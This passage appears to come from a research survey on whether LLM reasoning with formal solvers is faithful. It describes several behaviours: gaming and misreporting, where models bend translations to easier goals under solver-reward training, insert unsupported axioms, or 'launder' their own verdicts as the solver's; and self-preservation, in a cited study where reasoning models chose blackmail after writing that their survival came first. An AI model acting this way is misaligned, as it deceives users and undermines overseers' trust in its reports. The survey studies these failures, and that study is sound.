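The lock would have stopped GPT-5's proof in Case 177 but not DeepSeek-R1's. The mathematicians had the same difficulty with their own theorem, because Lean couldn't check whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The team and an author of the original result therefore read through the formal statement and all its definitions. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a prompt asking a model for a Lean proof about the rules of a game includes this warning: "A proof that is clean about the wrong system is worth nothing."

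A mechanical restriction should prevent the failures it covers better than an instruction would. When Amonkar and colleagues warned their models more sternly not to solve the problems themselves, the solving fell by only about a quarter. Hiding the values reduced it far more.

Letting the second stage send a failed translation back would remove one reason to invent axioms, but it would also show the translator which wordings don't lead to a proof. The translator could then revise the wording until one did.

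### Questions that don't supply the answer

Kim and colleagues' translators received the conclusion as part of the problem. Many mathematical questions instead ask for an unknown value, but Lean needs a definite statement to prove. For the question "What is the largest n with this property?", a translator can write that some largest n exists, or guess that the answer is 12 and write that into the theorem.

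In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 competition problems to translate, nearly all of them open questions, without solutions. An automated auditor found a guessed answer in 70.9 percent of the translations written in one step, but in only 2.7 percent of those produced by Sage, their own system. Sage first restates the question as a goal without an answer, then translates it in separate stages and revises the result using Lean's error messages and a model's comments on the translation's meaning.

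This is direct evidence that a translator often has an answer before any proof exists. It is less alarming than GPT-5's added axioms because the guess goes into the theorem rather than the premises, so a prover still has to prove it, and a wrong guess should fail. The format also encourages guessing, since a theorem with a specific value is the simplest to write.

In Sage, separating the translation step did keep the answer out of the premises, but Sage also uses repeated checks on meaning, so the separation alone may not explain the result. Leaving the answer open also has a weakness. If a question asks for all solutions, a prover can prove the statement "there is a set containing exactly the solutions" without finding any of them.

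### Contracts

Legal texts leave much unsaid, so a translator has more opportunities to add premises. Wang and colleagues describe a contract clause under which either party must return all materials on request. The statement to be judged was that the recipient may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. The model's translation included permissions, return obligations and clauses about duties that survive the contract, none of which had a basis in the text.

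This partly followed the prompt, which instructed the models to write out the assumptions behind a contract as explicit statements. People also find it hard to decide which assumptions a contract allows. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause was enough to support a statement.

If the models had distorted their translations to get a definite verdict, the solver should often have found support where there was none. It made this error less often than the models did when answering directly. The figures are percentages of all cases.

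| Model | Unsupported statement accepted, answering directly | Unsupported statement accepted, with solver | Supported statement judged undecided, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 27.3 |

Some of the improvement comes from programs that never produced a usable verdict, which were common with DeepSeek and Llama. Claude produced no such programs by the end, and its rate still fell from 20.3 to 3.9 percent. With every model, the solver more often missed real support than found support that wasn't there. These errors look like the result of translations that left things out. The invented clauses are real faults, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the models were writing premises to reach a chosen verdict. There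 was also less reason to expect this, because nobody had assigned the models a verdict.

### Plans that solve an easier problem

Training can distort translations even when it doesn't target a particular answer. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that translate a planning task into a formal description of the starting state, the goal and the possible actions. A solver then searches for a plan. If training rewards the model whenever the solver finds a plan, the model can get the reward by describing an easier task, for example by dropping one of three blocks from the goal.

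The researchers compared the formal descriptions with reference versions of the tasks. They call a solved description "faithful" if it matches the reference in meaning. All figures are percentages, and those in the last column are percentages of the solved tasks only.

| System, built on Qwen2.5-7B | Solved | Solved and correctly described | Solved but misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
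| Training on solver success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' training | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Training on solver success raised the number of solved tasks while slightly lowering the number solved as written. The first two rows come from different comparisons, so the small differences mean little, but the rise in misdescribed tasks from 22.1 to 35.7 percent is large. Weakened goals were the most common fault, at 38.4 percent of the misdescribed tasks. The untrained model's misdescriptions are probably ordinary mistakes. The increase after training is better evidence of bending, since training rewarded any error that made a task easier to solve. Bending didn't require the model to have a particular plan or to represent what it was doing as cheating.

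In Zhang and colleagues' own method, one model writes the description, predicts whether the solver will succeed, and repairs failed attempts. It is not obvious why this would preserve meaning, because the only outside feedback still comes from the solver. They argue on theoretical grounds that sharing most parameters between the three roles leaves the model less room to exploit the reward. Two of the reported results also seem to conflict. In one table, the system without the predicting role correctly solved 13 percent of the tasks in one domain, but in another, what appears to be the same system has a success rate of zero.

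### From the verdict to the reported answer

If a language model writes the answer that a user reads, an accurate translation and a correct solver verdict don't guarantee that answer. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model presents its own informal verdict as the solver's, so that the user sees a formalization that didn't produce the verdict. This occurred in 15.3 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 percent with Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6 percent after excluding invalid inputs.

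In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) tested whether five small open-weight models correctly reported a solver's verdict after a separate check had confirmed it. With a neutral prompt, four models always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. In a separate test, four of the models were given a prompt that pressed them to report the opposite verdict. Llama contradicted the solver 62 percent of the time, Qwen-2.5-14B 23 percent, Gemma-3-12B 17 percent and GPT-OSS-20B never. Misleading text placed alongside the verdict could also reverse the reported answer. Warning the models about such text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

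These reversals resemble the effect of the friend's opinion in the museum example, except that here the influence comes after the proof is finished, so a reader who checked the proof would find nothing wrong with it. Sometimes the model restated the solver's result correctly and then gave the opposite conclusion.

Huang and Deng recommend taking the model out of this step. If a fixed rule converts each verdict into an answer, a program can print the answer directly, as one version of Logic-LM does. They prove that this removes the gap if the formalization is accurate and the verdict is correct. Case 177 shows why the formalization must be accurate. A program that printed the result of GPT-5's proof would have answered "True" because of the added axiom, whereas GPT-5 answered "Uncertain".

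### Checking the premises before running the solver

The remaining remedies try to catch bad premises. The most reliable ones need a correct formalization to compare with the model's. *FormalTCS* (2026), a set of problems from theoretical computer science, includes a reference formalization for each theorem, and a program checks whether the model's version and the reference imply each other. Kim and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their models invented their own vocabulary for every problem.

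Without a reference translation, a system can compare several translations. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write 20 formalizations of each question from the American law school admission test. Each question has exactly one right option, so they discarded any formalization that allowed none or more than one, then took a majority vote among the rest. Discarding these formalizations raised accuracy from 45.1 to 78.4 percent.

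Requiring exactly one answer is a good filter for mistakes, since a misread constraint often leaves a puzzle with no solution or several. It would not catch a translation that wrongly favors one option, because that translation also allows exactly one answer, and the method never compares the premises with the original text. Ni and colleagues also found, as with Logic-LM, that code repaired until it runs may still be wrong. With a single GPT-4o formalization per question, accuracy fell from 45.7 to 36.5 percent when the limit on repair rounds rose from two to three, although about 98 percent of programs ran in both cases.

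*HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combines translations by two different models with several audits and review by human experts. This should catch more errors than repeated translation by one model, which may misread a sentence the same way each time. Li and colleagues saw the effect of such shared errors in a system that answered legal questions only if two translations by the same model led to the same result. With abstentions counted as errors, the system was at least as accurate as the better of two methods without a solver when it used any of three models whose two translations tended to err differently. It was 7.9 points less accurate than that method with each of the two models whose translations tended to share errors.

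They then added a check of each premise against its source. A language model reread the contract and judged whether it supported the facts behind the answer. The researchers kept the translations fixed, so any change came from the check alone:

| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 63 of 252 | 51 |
| Seed | 8 of 128 | 14 |

With DeepSeek, the check withheld a quarter of the wrong answers, but also nearly as many correct ones. With Seed, it withheld more correct answers than wrong ones. The check can still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. But most of the wrong answers passed the check, and Li and colleagues note that the checker can share the translator's misreading.

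Li and colleagues' stricter restriction, aimed directly at bent translations, bars a model from submitting any fact of a kind that only rules can establish. With a fixed rule linking medals won in a city to medals won at the Games held there, the system would have rejected DeepSeek-R1's premise about the last Olympics. The restriction needs a vocabulary fixed in advance. It also doesn't suit problems like ProofWriter's, where a premise may state that Gary is kind and a rule can also establish that someone is kind. In the main legal experiment, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the mechanically enforced version afterward by inserting forbidden conclusions into recorded translations.

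A translator could also work without seeing the conclusion, as Selection-Inference's inference model works without seeing the question. DeepSeek-R1 would then have had no theorem to match when it translated the sentence about Tokyo. Kim and colleagues gave their first stage both the premises and the conclusion, so their results don't show how well this would work. But a translator that doesn't know the conclusion may choose terms that don't connect with it, and a proof can then fail because of wording alone. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues' prompt has the model align the contract's terms with the statement's, which requires showing it both.

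## Tests that tell a cause from a later justification

Hiding the conclusion from a translator, or the question from an inference model, blocks one way an early answer can influence the final one, but others remain. Researchers can measure influence through these other routes by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer, such as a friend's opinion, and controlling which parts of the system receive it.

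### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) distinguishes influence that passes through an intermediate factor from influence that doesn't. In one example, an applicant's gender may affect a hiring decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's qualifications. If employers cannot learn an applicant's gender, any remaining effect must be indirect.

In a proof-tree system, the intermediate factor is the tree. Let q₀ be the question without the friend's opinion and q₁ the question with it. Let T(q) be the tree the system builds for question q, and let P(q, t) be the probability of the friend's answer when the answering part receives question q and tree t. Averaged over many runs, the effects are:

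- Total effect = P(q₁, T(q₁)) − P(q₀, T(q₀))
- Direct effect = P(q₁, T(q₀)) − P(q₀, T(q₀))
- Indirect effect = P(q₀, T(q₁)) − P(q₀, T(q₀))

Zaman and Srivastava used the same formulas for hints, with free-form reasoning in place of the tree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system answers that Ana has to pay for the museum in 40 percent of runs, and in 90 percent when the question says a friend thinks so. The total effect of the friend's opinion is 50 percentage points. If we include the opinion in the answering part's input but use the proof tree built without it, the rate is 50 percent, so the direct effect is 10 points. If we remove the opinion from that input but use the tree built with it, the rate is 80 percent, so the indirect effect is 40 points. The indirect effect is 40/50, or 80 percent, of the total.

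The two effects don't always add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, both effects are zero, even though the patient recovers when taking both.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on language models in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They altered questions, for example by changing Vulcan to Neptune in a question about whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. They then generated reasoning for both versions and paired each version with the reasoning for the other. On grade-school math, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points when they swapped the reasoning and by 1 point when they swapped the question. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 and 30 points, so it relied more on the question.

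A large direct effect can be appropriate. When Creswell and Shanahan's system judged whether the bald eagle is kind, negating the statement rightly reversed the answer but left the proof unchanged, so the whole effect was direct. The measure helps detect rationalization only if the change to the question shouldn't affect the answer.

### Why a share of 100 percent doesn't exclude an early answer

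In a system that is faithful by construction, the answering part receives only the tree. P(q, t) then doesn't depend on q, and we can write it as P(t):

- Direct effect = P(T(q₀)) − P(T(q₀)) = 0
- Indirect effect = P(T(q₁)) − P(T(q₀)) = total effect

The indirect share is therefore 100 percent whenever the friend's opinion has any effect. Neither line depends on how the system chooses its tree. The share would still be 100 percent if the selector formed an early answer E(q) and then picked a tree that leads to it, so that T(q) = Choose(E(q)).

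An extension of Pearl's hiring example shows the same thing. Suppose a recruiter who knows each applicant's gender decides which qualifications to mention to a manager who doesn't know it. Gender has no direct effect on the manager's decision, but the recruiter can still favor men by leaving out women's best qualifications.

Measuring the share in such a system only confirms that its parts are connected as designed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) ran into a similar problem. It measures how much of the effect of an AI agent's step passes through the agent's later steps, and it computes this indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. An earlier version reported that the direct and indirect effects added up almost perfectly to the total, but the current version drops this check because the subtraction guarantees that result.

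In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit. If two systems respond identically to every intervention in a set, any test that uses only those responses must give both the same score, even if the reasons produce the answer in one system and merely accompany it in the other. To tell the systems apart, researchers need different interventions or information about the systems' internal states.

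### Four causal types

Fu and colleagues sorted models into four types by whether random reasoning and a wrong suggestion in the question changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount on each task:

| | Wrong suggestion changes accuracy | Wrong suggestion makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Random reasoning changes accuracy** | Full connection | Causal chain |
| **Random reasoning makes no difference** | Common cause | Isolation |

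They consider the causal chain ideal, because the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the suggestion. They interpret a common cause as explaining an answer the model already had, and isolation as recalling a memorized one. Full connection is a mixture of reasoning and explaining. They tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each:

| Type | Ordinary models, % of cases | Reasoning models, % of cases |
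|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 30 | 63 |
| Common cause | 20 | 3 |
| Full connection | 23 | 30 |
| Isolation | 27 | 3 |

Training on problems with checkable answers seems to account for much of the difference. It increased the number of tasks on which one small model had causal chains from one to four. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output each had causal chains on three tasks, no more than the best ordinary model.

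The classification depends heavily on the significance threshold. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 8.2 points on 600 ProofWriter puzzles and by 4.9 points on 204 FOLIO problems. Only the ProofWriter drop was significant, so GPT-4 is classified as a causal chain on ProofWriter and as isolation on FOLIO, although it kept most of its accuracy on both.

Fu and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed when they added the suggestion, so they measured only its direct effect on the answer. This is a bigger problem for the dispute over proof trees, because a model still counts as an ideal causal chain if the suggestion changes its reasoning and the reasoning then changes its answer. The museum selector that picks its premises to suit a friend's opinion would also count as one.

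### What each test can exclude

One test is to change a displayed step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step affected the answer and wasn't only a later justification in that case, though an early answer may still have shaped the step. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which reasoning models chose to blackmail someone, often after writing that their own survival took priority. Removing such statements hardly affected the decision, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail affected it more.

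Macar and colleagues had to generate the rest of the reasoning repeatedly, because models often restate a deleted idea later. A proof-tree system could likewise reselect a deleted premise, so a tester should also remove it from the context. They also found that models ignored handwritten insertions more often than sentences the same model had produced at that point. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11.4 percent of the model's own sentences. A handwritten edit can therefore make a step look less important than it is.

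Deletion tests can score unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared a standard deletion score with experts' labels of whether reasoning was faithful. The score is the average change in the probability of the answer when one step is removed, so faithful reasoning should score higher. Among correct answers, it averaged 0.230 for reasoning labeled faithful and 0.405 for reasoning labeled unfaithful. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again, whereas a rationalization written around one answer stops supporting it when a step is removed. An inference model that doesn't receive the question would be less able to restore the missing step, so the reversal may not carry over to proof trees.

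Researchers still use this test despite these problems. For example, Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* proposes a standard way of corrupting reasoning text and applies it to eleven leading models.

**Replacing the context.** If a system's accuracy collapses when it receives the wrong facts, as Selection-Inference's did, the system wasn't answering from the question and its memory alone. But abstentions can exaggerate the collapse, and a selector that chose premises to support an early answer would fail in the same way. Swapping in facts that support a different answer has a similar weakness, because the selector might form a new early answer from those facts and then choose premises to support it.

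One test is to ask the system for a proof of each answer in turn. If it can prove only the right answer, then an answer chosen before the proof was written could have led to an acceptable proof only if it was right. Kim and colleagues' models came close to this when told which verdict to prove. If the system can prove both answers, it is able to rationalize, but it may not have done so when it was free to choose. In free-form reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues found models that argued for "yes" to a question and also to its reverse. Failure to find a proof can also mislead, since a weak search may miss a proof that exists.

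**Searching for an equally good proof of the rival answer** tests the problem rather than the system. A separate program searches the same context for a proof of the other answer that meets the same standard. If no such proof exists, a biased selector can't have changed which answer had a good proof. If one does exist, as with the museum's six premises, something not shown in the tree decided between the two proofs. It could have been an early answer or a good reason.

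For small puzzles with explicit rules, such as ProofWriter's, the search for rival proofs can be complete. With thousands of science facts and informal inference steps, failing to find a rival proof is weaker evidence that none exists, and a judge has to decide whether two proofs are equally good.

**Reading an early answer before selection.** Researchers use a probe to predict the final answer from the selector's activations before it has picked any premises. This is the only one of the five tests that looks for the early answer itself. If the probe fails, an early answer becomes less likely, though the probe may have missed it. If the probe succeeds, the selector may still have worked out the answer from the context and then listed the premises it used. Mohammad and colleagues include early predictability in their detector but don't treat it as direct evidence of unfaithfulness. To confirm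 or rule out the pattern question → early answer → reasons → final answer, researchers would have to change the early answer inside the selector and see whether it picks different premises.

A probe's training examples also affect what it can detect. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given answer, and in every model, probes could distinguish the resulting reasoning from real problem-solving. But in the two models they tested further, these probes did no better than chance on expert-labeled reasoning. Probes trained on reasoning that a hint had swayed did better in some cases. A probe trained on a selector that was told to rationalize might therefore fail to detect a selector that rationalizes unprompted.

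### Testing the tests

Nobody can look up whether a particular piece of reasoning was faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats a model's internal reasoning path as unobservable, so its experts based their labels on visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text. This method would miss a well-written rationalization.

The labels are also closely tied to whether the answer was right. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69 percent of the reasoning labeled unfaithful led to a wrong answer. Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.70, at least as good as any automatic score they tried. A language model judge did better, at 0.78. Among wrong answers alone, no automatic score was detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUC fell to 0.68. The experts could probably see which answers were wrong, so some of this pattern may reflect how they labeled the texts.

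Tests meant to measure the same property also give conflicting results. For one small Llama model, Zaman and Srivastava examined reasoning that had failed the hint test because it didn't mention the hint. They could check some of these cases with a second test, which makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, and at least half of those cases passed it.

Another approach is to create cases where the true reason is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave one copy of a model the false information that Berlin is the capital of France and another copy that London is. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should score an explanation higher when it matches the false information that copy was given. All seven tests they tried often failed to beat random guessing.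 The method works only if the altered fact is the model's real reason, which the researchers had to check separately.

A detector that works on average may still be unreliable in a single case. Mohammad and colleagues tested detectors on almost 15,000 pieces of reasoning and attributed over 80 percent of the instability in their results to random variation between runs. An existing detector, averaged over four runs, scored 0.71 on their scale, compared with 0.72 for their new detector.

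### An experiment with two valid chains

A hint offers a way around the missing ground truth, because the experimenter knows that it is there and which answer it favors. The following experiment would apply this to the selector:

1. Write questions whose context contains two valid chains of equal length that lead to opposite answers, as in the museum example. Vary the order of the premises.
2. Run the system without a hint, with a hint toward "yes" and with a hint toward "no".
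3. Show the hint only to the selector. In Selection-Inference, the halter and the value function also receive the question, so they must get a version without the hint.
4. Record which chain the selector picks, and count how often it matches the hint.

Suppose there are 200 questions and the selector picks as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Hint to the selector | Chain for "yes" | Chain for "no" | Neither |
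|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 84 | 20 |
| Toward "yes" | 150 | 34 | 16 |
| Toward "no" | 44 | 138 | 18 |

The selections followed the hint in 288 of 400 runs (150 + 138), or 72 percent. Without a hint, the selector picked the same chains in 48 and 42 percent of runs, an average of 45 percent. The hint therefore raised the selection rate by 27 percentage points. If the inference model made no mistakes, every completed tree would be valid and the indirect share would be 100 percent, so neither measure would reveal the hint's influence. A rate of 46 percent with the hint would have meant that it made almost no difference.

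A second set of questions should have only one valid chain, with the hint pointing to the wrong answer. This would measure how well the structure protects against a bad hint when the premises support only one answer. The different views make these predictions:

| View | Two valid chains | One valid chain |
|---|---|---|
| The tree shows why the system gave its answer | The hint barely changes the selections | The hint barely changes the selections |
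| The selector can start from an answer | The selections follow the hint and the trees stay valid | The hint may cause failed searches, but rarely a valid proof of the wrong answer |
| A proof should be judged by checking it | Checking one tree is not enough, whatever the selector does | A valid proof is equally good with or without the hint |

Any of these results is compatible with the claim that the system computed its answer from the tree. A high rate of following the hint would count against the stronger claim that the tree shows why the system answered as it did, while a low rate would support it, at least for this system and this kind of hint.

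A friend's opinion can be real evidence, so a sensible selector might give it some weight. To avoid this, the hint could report the result of a coin toss instead. The selector might also just match words in the hint to words in the premises. To check for this, a control hint could use the same words without favoring an answer, for example by mentioning that a friend wondered whether Ana has to pay.

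No one appears to have published this experiment on a structured system. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave misleading cues to a system that answers subquestions separately, but they measured the effect on accuracy, not on which subquestions the model wrote. Arakelyan and colleagues compared a model's simulated search with a real run of the same code. Both the simulation and the run start after the model has written the code, so comparing them can't show whether an answer the model reached earlier shaped that code.

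The closest experiment, by Macar and colleagues, used free-form reasoning. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 points more common. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences.

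The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as sentences of reasoning were added, with no jump at any one sentence. Some of this rise is expected, because the reasoning was selected for ending in that answer, and unhinted reasoning that ended there might have had the same effect. But the gradual rise suggests that a hint can affect the answer through many small choices, such as which fact to recall, without the model settling on an answer at the start.

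A selector could also follow a hint without having an early answer. Probing its activations before each choice, on longer chains that share their first few premises, would help distinguish an early answer from a gradual influence of the hint. The probe should detect an early answer while the chains are still the same, but a gradual influence only as they diverge.
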